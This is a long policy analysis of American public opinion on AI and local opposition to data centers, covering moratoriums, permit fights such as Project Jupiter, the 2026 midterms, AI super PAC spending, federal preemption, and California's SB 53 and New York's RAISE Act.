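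Most Americans want the United States to lead the world in AI. In the same survey, 43 percent called this extremely or very important, and 34 percent somewhat important. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". If both polls describe the same public, at least 63 percent of adults want the standards and consider leadership at least somewhat important.

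These views can be compatible, since someone might think that safer products win more customers or want to slow China down as well. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported export controls on AI hardware and software.

People express more concern about safety when pollsters let them rate each goal separately. Ortutay and Sanders report that in AP-NORC's September poll, about eight in 10 adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the government, while slightly under half said this about competing with China. Respondents can call every goal very important, so the gap between the two ratings is more informative than either number alone.

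Older people and Republicans care most about U.S. leadership in AI. In Pew's survey, 56 percent of those 65 and older called it extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Among Republicans, 54 percent told Pew that leadership matters this much, but the same share told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast. A Republican president who refuses to slow AI development can therefore find both substantial support and substantial unease in his own party.

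Even among national security experts, most of those surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey.

None of these pollsters told respondents how far ahead China would get or what it might do with its lead. Support for caution would probably fall if pollsters described a Chinese military advantage, and rise if they said China had agreed to slow down too. The public seems willing to accept some competitive risk for safety, but nobody has established how much.

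### Other countries, and the trouble with polling China

People in richer countries tend to be more afraid of AI, even where many use it every day. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West", according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). Ipsos found a similar divide in its 2026 survey of 32 countries, with more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that most Americans consider AI's current effect on society mixed, but 35 percent call it negative and only 10 percent positive.

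Since worried people in rich countries keep using AI, their worry costs the labs little unless it turns into votes or refused permits.

The Chinese figures need more caution than the rest. Ipsos polls China online and says its respondents there are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole, and they probably have the most to gain from AI. Respondents may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the whole gap between Chinese and American enthusiasm in the 2024 Ipsos poll. Chinese citizens who dislike AI also have far fewer ways to organize against it than Americans do, an important difference that even a perfectly accurate poll would not measure.

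### How many people put AI first

Every month Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. From January to July 2026, less than half a percent named the advance of computers and technology, except in April, when 1 percent did. In July, 28 percent named the government or poor leadership, 12 percent immigration and 11 percent the cost of living.

Other categories may include some worry about AI. Someone who expects software to take their job might answer "unemployment", and someone who lives near a data center might answer "inflation". But only 1 percent named unemployment in July, so that category could include little worry about AI.

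The Argument's poll, from May 29 to June 3, found somewhat more interest, with 6 percent of voters listing AI among their top two issues. Gallup asked a different question, so the difference doesn't show that AI was becoming a higher priority. Surprisingly, 25 percent of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but didn't list it in their top two. About 2 percent thought extinction was likely and did list AI, so most of the 6 percent must have had other reasons for listing it.

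This may be because people don't really believe what they tell pollsters about extinction, or think it is far off. They may also think they can do nothing about it, since 39 percent told AP-NORC that neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI, more than chose either party.

The figures on priorities from Gallup and The Argument predate the most alarming news about AI agents, which came in the late summer and fall. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centers were prominent in major midterm races by October. Candidates' interest is a decent sign that voters were coming to care more about the issue, though candidates may also be responding to a small number of very angry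 residents. A small group can be enough to influence local politics, because town boards hear from the residents who attend meetings.

### What people are angry about, and whether it will last

Much of the anger is about money and power. In March, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). Fewer felt personally threatened. Annenberg found that 41 percent of workers were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Americans also worry about children, and 79 percent told YouGov that they were concerned about technology's effect on children's development.

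These groups could join forces against the same company, but cheaper electricity would satisfy only some of them.

Public anger may also fade. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". At first only specialists care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can fix it. Next they learn what a solution would require, which often includes giving up benefits they enjoy. Interest declines as some people get discouraged and others get bored, and a newer issue takes over. After that, the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals.

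Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it, if it came from arrangements that benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it was no longer exciting. AI fits the first two conditions fairly well for now. Most people don't live near a data center and haven't lost a job to software, and many like their chatbot. Large layoffs would change that. AI is unlikely to meet the third condition soon, because new models keep producing new incidents.

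Downs expected pollution to hold public attention longer than most issues, partly because people could see it and could blame a small group of rich and powerful people. Opponents of data centers have the same advantages. He also noted that agencies and programs created during a period of public attention usually survive after it ends, much as strict nuclear rules outlasted the protests.

Some grievances will probably fade faster than others. A household that blames a data center for its electricity bill gets a reminder every month. Fear of extinction depends on news, and most people could forget about it after a year without a serious incident, even as the danger continued to grow.

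## Local consent and the supply of computing power

People who dislike AI have the most direct power over it when a company wants to build a data center near them. A town board can refuse to rezone the land, and a state agency can withhold an air permit. The company also needs lasting acceptance from its neighbors, known as a social license.

### Permits and social licenses

The term "social license" comes from mining. In 1996 a drainage tunnel failed at a copper mine in the Philippines and poured waste into a river. The Canadian company Placer Dome owned about 40 percent of the mine. The next year Jim Cooney, a Placer Dome executive, told a World Bank meeting that mining companies needed a "social license" from local communities as well as permits from governments.

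An agency issues a permit under published rules, and a company can go to court if the agency revokes it unfairly. Residents can withdraw a social license, their informal acceptance of a project, whenever they like. Peru's government approved the $4.8 billion Conga gold mine in 2010. A year later its owners, led by the American company Newmont, suspended construction after mass protests over the lakes the mine would have destroyed, and they never finished the mine.

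Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, consultants who worked with mining communities, think a social license comes in degrees. Residents tolerate a project if they consider it legitimate, approve of it if they also find the company credible, and identify with it if they fully trust the company. A company can lose legitimacy by negotiating in secret, and credibility by breaking a promise. To regain either, it usually has to make commitments that outsiders can check and keep them for years.

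Money alone may not help once people distrust a company. *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026* (Thompson and Richesin, 2026) reports that a volunteer fire department in Oklahoma turned down $250,000 from Google because it feared losing the public's support.

Critics say companies use the idea of a social license to manage opponents. John Owen and Deanna Kemp, Australian researchers who study mining, argued in 2013 that the industry cared more about reducing open resistance than about what communities needed. Since there is no document to check, a company can also announce that it has a social license, and it can choose which residents count as the community.

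By the time of a public hearing, experienced data center developers have heard every concern and know how to sell the project around it, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. Developers who expect to lose a vote increasingly withdraw first, so that opponents in other counties can't cite the refusal. All three writers work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts to technology companies and investors.

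Early meetings with residents can improve a project, so holding them isn't always cynical. But whether residents can refuse the project matters more. According to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), Pennsylvania made local government consent a condition for state permits in 2026. This gave residents more power to refuse and made part of the social license a legal requirement.

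### Why data centers are the weak point

A data center stays on one site for decades, while most of what AI companies need can move. Researchers can change cities, chips arrive by plane, and customers can use a model from anywhere. The data center's neighbors bear most of the local burden, while its users live all over the world.

Data centers also bring their neighbors few permanent jobs. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of local pauses on construction, estimates that a very large data center may employ only 50 to 150 people once it is running. Such a center can use up to 50 times as much electricity per square foot as a typical commercial building, and its fans and generators make noise around the clock.

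Many towns had no zoning rules for data centers, which aren't quite warehouses, offices or light factories. Bommarito found that this gap was the reason local governments cited most often for moratoriums, or temporary halts to new data centers.

### How opponents stop or delay a project

Zoning is usually the first obstacle. American states let local governments decide what owners may build on their land. Since a 1926 Supreme Court decision, judges have upheld zoning rules if reasonable people could disagree about them. That makes it hard to overturn a well-drafted moratorium, in which a council stops accepting or approving applications while its staff study the effects and write permanent rules. Moratoriums typically last six months to a year.

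Many moratoriums are badly drafted, though. Of 348 texts that Bommarito analyzed, 59 percent did not define what they were pausing. Local governments in Virginia and Pennsylvania cannot impose moratoriums. Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data center market, instead ended automatic approval in its main industrial districts, so developers there now need a special exception.

A moratorium can also end in approval. Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day pause after less than five weeks because it had already written new zoning rules. Social Circle, Georgia, replaced its pause with a special permit requirement. A 90-day pause in Douglas County, Georgia, appears to have expired without any new rules.

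Moratoriums spread partly because developers blocked in one town take the same proposal to the next, which often reacts the same way. Bommarito thinks this has made it hard for developers to find anywhere that will take an application in whole regions, such as southeastern Michigan.

The electricity grid is the next obstacle. A utility has to study whether its lines can carry the extra load, and Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait for a connection at seven to 10 years in several metropolitan areas. Some companies avoid the wait by generating power on site, but they then usually need air permits and a gas supply, which give opponents more decisions to challenge. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) lists local backlash among the threats to such projects.

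Opponents can also oppose tax breaks. Arizona lawmakers moved to suspend a sales tax exemption for data centers for three years, which would save the state about $57 million through 2029, according to Xinhua's *Data center backlash tests U.S. AI expansion* (2026). That is too little to stop much construction, since a single project can cost billions, but it could affect which state a developer chooses.

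Residents can challenge a permit in court, and a few months of litigation can make a developer miss a deadline with its customer. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports that developers sue too. A small town may not be able to afford a long case. A vote against a project doesn't always stop it. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data center, and construction began weeks later, according to Fortune (2026).

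### New York, Texas and New Mexico

In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on data centers that use more than about 20 megawatts. In July Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order pausing environmental permits for larger facilities. McGuireWoods calls New York the first state with a moratorium on the largest data centers. The moratorium has delayed nearly 1 gigawatt of capacity, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). That is about 2 percent of what the industry may add in 2027. The order shows that a governor can delay large projects by pausing permits, but New York was a minor site for new construction.

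Texas matters far more because developers plan more capacity there than in any other state. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit in the summer of 2026, and the state halted new data center connections to its grid until the audit was done. Davis and Olson report that this is adding months of delay.

Public anger explains only part of that delay. By April, companies had asked the Texas grid operator for more than 410 gigawatts of new connections, nearly five times the grid's record demand. Data centers accounted for over 87 percent of the requests. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss 311 gigawatts as "phantom" demand from projects that will probably never be built. Any grid operator would need to sort through such a queue, and an audit that removed speculative requests could help serious developers later.

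Opposition had a clearer role in Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus in southern New Mexico for Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. Its developers planned to generate their own electricity with gas turbines. A plant that can emit 250 tons or more of nitrogen oxides a year faces stricter federal rules, so the developers applied for two separate plants, listing annual emissions of 248.9 tons for one and just under 250 tons for the other. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, respectively.

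Local pressure and strict permitting led to a much cleaner design for the campus. In March 2026 regulators ordered a hearing and moved their deadline from April to July, citing about 7,155 public comments and the developers' plan to change the application. In April Oracle, the company behind the campus, withdrew the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

The fuel cells still needed gas, and the project had no approved pipeline. New Mexico's land office had refused to let one cross state land, and the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. In May federal regulators began a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues then moved their estimate for first power to 2029. Oracle still told investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027, but by September it was taking steps to protect itself from the costs of delay.

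The developers were partly responsible for this, because they had chosen a site without a gas supply and signed contracts that left little room for error. But according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, organized opposition slowed every step. They conclude that such opposition rarely stops a well-funded project and more often delays it by enough months that it misses its deadlines.

### Counting moratoriums and cancellations

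No public agency keeps a count of local moratoriums. Bommarito's survey found 222 measures by April 2026 through AI-assisted searches of about 4,400 documents, such as ordinances and meeting minutes. About 207 covered data centers, and a few targeted only solar farms, batteries or cryptocurrency mining. Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* website (2026) lists 148 as in force, 24 as pending or proposed and 50 as replaced, expired or rescinded.

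The pace then rose sharply. Davis and Olson cite Bommarito's data showing eight new data center moratoriums in June 2025 and 173 in June 2026. They put the total at more than 300 by the end of October, without separating those still in force from those that had ended. In *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, Adhikari (2026) used the minutes and agendas of local government meetings to find 632 jurisdictions that had recently paused construction. Adhikari wrote for a company that sells such records and may have used a looser definition of a moratorium.

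Even 632 localities would be under 2 percent of America's roughly 39,000 counties, cities and townships. A moratorium does not hinder the industry in a place where no developer wants to build. Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause, which the governor vetoed, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found less than 5 megawatts of planned capacity in the state.

Cancellations are better evidence that opposition has reduced supply. Heatmap, a news outlet that also sells data on energy projects, counts the data centers that developers canceled after local opposition. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that the projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of power. Fortune, whose figures for earlier years match Heatmap's, reports record cancellations in the first quarter of 2026.

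Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) uses a broader measure that counts both blocked and delayed projects. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's count for the second quarter.

| Period | Canceled after opposition | Blocked or delayed by opposition |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | – |
| 2025 | 25 | At least 48, worth $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | More than 20 | At least 75, worth about $130 billion |
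| April to June 2026 | – | 45, worth $68 billion |

If both trackers cover roughly the same projects, delays outnumbered cancellations by more than two to one in early 2026. The dollar values include projects that may open a few months late, and developers often announce more than they can finance, so $130 billion is a poor estimate of how much investment opponents prevented.

Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* (2026) reports that opponents were contesting 99 of 770 planned data centers in January 2026, and that about 40 percent of projects that face sustained opposition are canceled. If opposition to all 99 lasted, developers would cancel about 40 projects, or 5 percent of the total. The number of contested sites has probably risen since January.

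### Capacity in 2027 and 2028

Construction has continued despite this. SemiAnalysis estimates that the industry could add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027, according to Davis and Olson. Nearly half of that capacity is in advanced construction, and developers have signed $1 trillion in leases.

Other forecasters are less confident. Techstrong.it, a technology news site, reports that JPMorgan thinks developers have not started building 60 percent of the capacity they plan for 2027, and that Goldman Sachs expects only about half of the AI capacity planned through 2028 to arrive on time. Sightline Climate, a data firm, estimates that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

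Knuhtsen and colleagues reject Sightline's figures for the United States. Sightline found only about 5 gigawatts under construction there, but SemiAnalysis's satellite images show more than that for the two largest cloud companies alone. Knuhtsen and colleagues also argue that many of the supposedly late projects were never realistic. One developer had not yet found a customer when it announced a data center that would open in under a year. SemiAnalysis had left such projects out of its forecasts for 2026, so those forecasts barely changed in six months.

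A steady forecast can still be wrong, but the satellite images are better evidence than press releases. The disagreement is largely about which projects count as planned. Half of the industry looks late if forecasts include every announced project, but much less of it does when they count only those with land, power and permits.

Many projects are late for reasons unrelated to protests. In New Jersey, the developer of a campus for the cloud company Nebius promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025 and delivered about 25, because equipment arrived late and installation took longer than expected. Transformers, turbines and skilled workers are scarce. These delays can also overlap with those caused by opposition. If a site has to wait until 2028 for its turbines, a hearing that holds up its air permit until 2027 does not delay it further.

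Opposition also takes years to reduce computing capacity, because a data center can take more than four years from the purchase of land to opening. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who wrote in June before New York and Texas acted, may therefore be right that moratoriums barely affect capacity in 2026. A town that rejects a proposal now reduces the capacity available in 2028 or later.

Most US data centers due in 2027 are already under construction (Curi, 2026, *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*), but analysts estimate that about 60 percent of the capacity planned for 2028 is at risk of delay (Curi, 2026, *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand*). They made that estimate after the November elections, in which Texas elected a governor who had promised to keep a moratorium until lawmakers passed new rules.

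Texas accounts for 41 percent of the new capacity due in 2028, so it probably makes up about two-thirds of the capacity at risk. If Texas settled its rules within six months, the share facing a serious delay could fall to around 20 percent. Capacity at risk may still be built, and most political analysts do not expect the winning candidates to block construction permanently.

### What a delay would do to training and everyday use

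A rough calculation can show how much a delay of this size might matter. These are its assumptions:

- US data centers use 66 gigawatts in 2027, up from 31 in 2025, as Goldman Sachs forecast in figures that Xinhua reports. Growth then continues at the same rate and would add 30 gigawatts in 2028, for a total of 96.
- In the severe case, 60 percent of the 2028 addition (18 gigawatts) arrives a year late. In the mild case, half of that 18 gigawatts arrives six months late. If openings are spread evenly over the year, about 4.5 gigawatts are then missing at the end of 2028.
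- A frontier lab that planned to have 10 gigawatts loses the same share as the country. It had meant to use 4 gigawatts for research and training and 6 to serve customers.
- The computing power the lab uses for training would otherwise triple every year, through better chips as well as more electricity.

| At the end of 2028 | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in total capacity | 5% | 19% |
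| The lab cuts both uses equally | Training about half a month behind | Training about 2.3 months behind |
| The lab protects training | 8% less for customers | 31% less for customers |
| The lab protects customers | Training about 1.4 months behind | Training about 7 months behind |

If new computing power were delayed, a lab that believes it is in a race would probably protect its training runs first. Customers would then notice the delay before researchers did, through higher prices, slower answers or tighter usage limits. The lab couldn't do this for long, though, because customers help pay for the training.

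The results are sensitive to the first assumption. Goldman Sachs's figures cover all data centers, but AI accounts for a larger share of new ones than of old ones. If AI used half of the 66 gigawatts and all of the new capacity, its shortfall in the severe case would be about 29 percent. However, big developers keep spare sites and could bring some of them forward, which would shrink the shortfall.

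National totals also obscure a difference between training models and answering customers' questions. A company can send a customer's question to any data center with free chips. The largest training runs need huge numbers of chips with very fast connections between them, so they depend on a few giant campuses. A delay at the campus a lab had chosen for its next model could delay that model even if the country had plenty of capacity elsewhere. Opponents who want to slow frontier AI would therefore achieve more by delaying that campus than by stopping dozens of ordinary data centers, if they could identify it.

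### What companies now offer

Companies had begun to offer communities more before the November elections. Curi reports that Amazon has set aside $1 billion over five years for communities that host its data centers, and that Microsoft has published a community pledge. OpenAI promised tens of millions of dollars for priorities such as school lunches, parks and emergency services. It also wants people to call data centers "compute campuses", which some consumer advocates consider a gimmick.

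Meta announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Teachers in Louisiana received $50,000 bonuses after Meta built a huge data center there. Some companies also offer communities dividends, labor protections and environmental concessions.

These sums are small compared with the cost of construction. Amazon's $1 billion for the whole country is a twentieth of the $20 billion it plans to invest in Pennsylvania alone. The money also doesn't address the most common complaints, since bonuses for teachers don't protect neighbors' water supply or lower their electricity bills.

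Several large developers have offered to pay for power and grid upgrades, which would help with that bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, found in October 2026 that major technology companies do not cover the full infrastructure costs of their data centers. She also found that they still seek billions of dollars in tax breaks and still use nondisclosure agreements, as Curi reports. Warren is a longtime critic of these companies, but her report draws on what they told her and two other senators.

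The terms of an offer may matter more than its size, because a company can quietly drop a pledge unless a contract lets the city enforce it. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports that four cities had negotiated comprehensive development agreements by August 2026. St. Louis obtained about $15 million in community benefits in return for one proposed project.

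Companies may accept stricter terms to avoid a long delay. Paying for power and local benefits makes a data center more expensive, but opening it years late can cost far more. If residents settle for cheaper electricity and a new fire station, the company gets its computing power, and opposition shifts more of the cost of the AI race onto companies without slowing it much.

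## How opposition becomes law, and how it is resisted

Opponents of AI need laws to constrain more than one project at a time, but legislators hear from companies far more often than from most voters.

### Why a majority can lose

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often beat large ones in politics. Suppose a rule on AI is worth $10 a year to each of 100 million households and costs five companies $100 million each. The public gains $1 billion and the companies lose $500 million. But a household has little reason to spend a week lobbying for $10, especially since it gets the benefit whether it helps or not. Each company can spend tens of millions to stop the rule and still come out ahead.

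The political scientist James Q. Wilson described how the larger group sometimes wins anyway. A politician or campaigner takes up its cause, usually after a scandal or disaster has made the issue salient, and builds a career on it. The politician has to expect to gain more votes from the issue than the industry can take away by spending against her. A visible target helps, because voters can easily check whether she kept her promise.

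Olson's problem doesn't hold back opposition to data centers, because their neighbors are a small group with a lot at stake. Rules on how labs test their models have no such group behind them. Opposition to construction should therefore become law more easily than fear of superintelligence, as it did in 2026.

Some opponents bypassed legislators. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, describes how communities turned to ballot measures after Maine's governor vetoed a statewide data center moratorium. Ballot measures also take organization. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that backers of an amendment to Ohio's constitution to ban data centers above 25 megawatts failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July. They are now aiming for November 2027.

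### What voters decided in November 2026

On November 3 the Democrats won control of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans, according to the Associated Press's *AI data centres took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Mansoor (2026) reports in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* that the new governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all promised moratoriums on data center construction.

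Some of those promises are firmer than others. Gina Hinojosa of Texas campaigned on keeping the state's existing halt until lawmakers address water, electricity, air and property rights in a session that ends in mid-2027. *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (Curi, 2026) reports that the winners in Ohio and Georgia favor restrictions, but the form of those restrictions is not yet clear.

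A governor acting alone can pause state permits, as New York's did, but permanent rules need a legislature. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists the Texas House among the chambers that Democrats gained, but not the Texas Senate, so Hinojosa will need Republican votes in the Senate. A deadlock would prolong the halt, which gives the industry a reason to accept some rules. In Ohio, Republicans lost their supermajority in the state House but kept their majority.

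Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, also reports that Democrats won a third seat on Georgia's five-member Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity rates, and will control it for the first time since 1996. They had won the other two in special elections in 2025, when electricity bills were a major issue.

Voters in 10 states also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and chose to limit development in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for large developments.

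Other tallies differ mainly because they count different things. Voters approved 27 measures against data centers and defeated 13 that favored them, for a total of 40 results against data centers. Curi's early count of about two dozen included only restrictions that had passed. Mansoor cites a research firm's figure of close to 40 proposals passed, which probably includes the defeated measures.

Tallies also cover different periods. Opponents won all six votes held earlier in 2026, so Ballotpedia, the election encyclopedia that published Bonatesta's figures, puts their record for the year at 46 to 1. Three more votes in December will bring the year's total to 50 votes. A tally of 43 to 1 has also circulated. It matches neither the November record nor the record for the year, so it probably comes from a list with slightly different rules on what to include.

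Twenty of the 27 measures that passed were bans or moratoriums. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 of the 41 measures in Ohio. In September, 31 of the 38 measures then on Ballotpedia's list had qualified through citizens' petitions, so those places already had enough opponents to gather the signatures. The results therefore can't show how an average American town would vote. But many of the margins were large. Ruddock names Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton among the Ohio communities where restrictions won more than 70 percent of the vote.

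### How much of this was about AI

The party that holds the White House usually loses seats in midterm elections, and in 2026 Republicans lost them almost everywhere. By November 5 Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats, and Republicans had not gained seats in any chamber. Democrats gained 308 in 2018, during Trump's first term. Hardly anyone was campaigning on AI then, so a swing of this size can happen without AI as an issue.

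Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) suggests that AI cost Republicans seats. The magazine rated every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. But Newsweek doesn't compare them with the Republicans who won. If 85 percent of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 13 boosters among the 15 losers even if AI had no effect on the results. Republicans also scored much higher than Democrats on support for data centers, so an ordinary swing against the party would unseat many data center supporters, whatever voters thought of data centers.

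Data centers were not among the top issues for most voters, according to the Associated Press. They may still have helped Democrats by giving them a local example of a bigger issue. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, tied them to the cost of living. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about the president's data centers than about her constituents' bills. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one. That spending suggests the campaigns thought voters cared about the subject, though they may have been wrong.

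The ballot measures are much better evidence than the candidates' results, because people could vote on data centers without choosing a party. In a Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell cites, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction, far more than either party can hope to win in a statewide race there. Hostility to technology companies had limits, though. The morning after the election, a California tax on billionaires' wealth that many technology leaders had fought appeared to be losing.

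None of these early analyses compared districts that had a contested data center with similar districts that didn't, which would be a better test. AI probably added a little to a large swing and decided few races by itself. But whatever the reason they won, the new governors can now pause permits and have publicly promised to do so.

### The money

Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts combined spending by AI and cryptocurrency groups at $250 million. About $170 million of that was crypto money, according to White's later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). AI groups spent the remaining $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

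The two dominant networks were Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Both get money from the AI industry. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Anthropic is a major backer of Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network on the condition that none of it go to elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

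Donations far exceeded spending on candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies and a few individuals had given over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits by late September. Some of it was still in the bank after the election, including just over $20 million at Leading the Future.

The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than two-fifths of it on a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, was running for Congress. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025, when he was not close to leading the race. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had helped him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

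| Contest | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 to $4.8 million for Graham, by different counts | – | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Buckhout in her primary | – | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | – | $600,000 against Evans | Evans lost |
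| Alabama 2nd District | – | $960,000 for Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | – | $263,000 for Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Backing safe candidates can be a sensible way to buy goodwill, and it produces a high win rate. White found that Fairshake, the crypto network on which Leading the Future was modeled, won all 74 races in which its candidate was favored but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Sledge's sources thought AI donors had also realized that their support could hurt a candidate. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

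Ads funded by AI super PACs often avoided the subject of AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online ad campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A candidate who wins with ads like these has no mandate on AI but may still feel indebted to the super PACs that paid for them.

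Party seems to have mattered more than views on AI. Most Republicans in close races lost, whether Leading the Future or Public First backed them. Rich candidates without an AI cause did no better. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (Gioino, 2026) lists among the losers the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson, who had spent heavily on their own races. The failure of AI money in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what it could do in a year that favors Republicans, or in a committee hearing that gets little public attention.

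### Who may regulate

AI companies would gain more from federal preemption than from winning any seat in Congress, because one federal law could override rules in all 50 states. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for 10 years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill but failed.

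The coalition against preemption was unusually broad. Some Republicans feared for children's safety or for jobs, and others disliked any federal limit on the states. Weigel quotes Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, defending states' right to make their own laws on AI. By 2026 the vote had become a campaign issue, in line with the political calculation Wilson described. Curi reports that Democratic groups ran ads against House Republicans who had supported the ban on state laws, and that Democrats unseated incumbents in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania.

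After Congress refused, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funds from states with laws the administration considered onerous. Only Congress or the courts can override a state law, so the order mostly made states less certain that their laws would survive.

In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that City Journal, a magazine published by a free-market think tank, described as a retreat from complete preemption because it would leave policing, zoning and government purchasing to the states. The framework would still override state laws that conflict with a national strategy for leading the world in AI. City Journal doubted that Congress would pass it and thought the administration had already lost control of the issue.

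Under the framework, towns could still refuse to rezone land for a data center, which would slow whoever wanted to build there, but states might lose the power to set safety rules that apply to every large lab.

Congress has still not passed preemption. The outgoing Republican majority could attach it to another essential bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027. After that, supporters will need Democratic leaders to bring it to a vote and would probably have to offer them binding federal rules in return. That might suit the larger labs, which would rather follow one strict law than many different ones.

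### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US state law aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have to:

- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from one incident, and then follow it
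- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger
- send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

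New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and covers much the same companies. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up a state office to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

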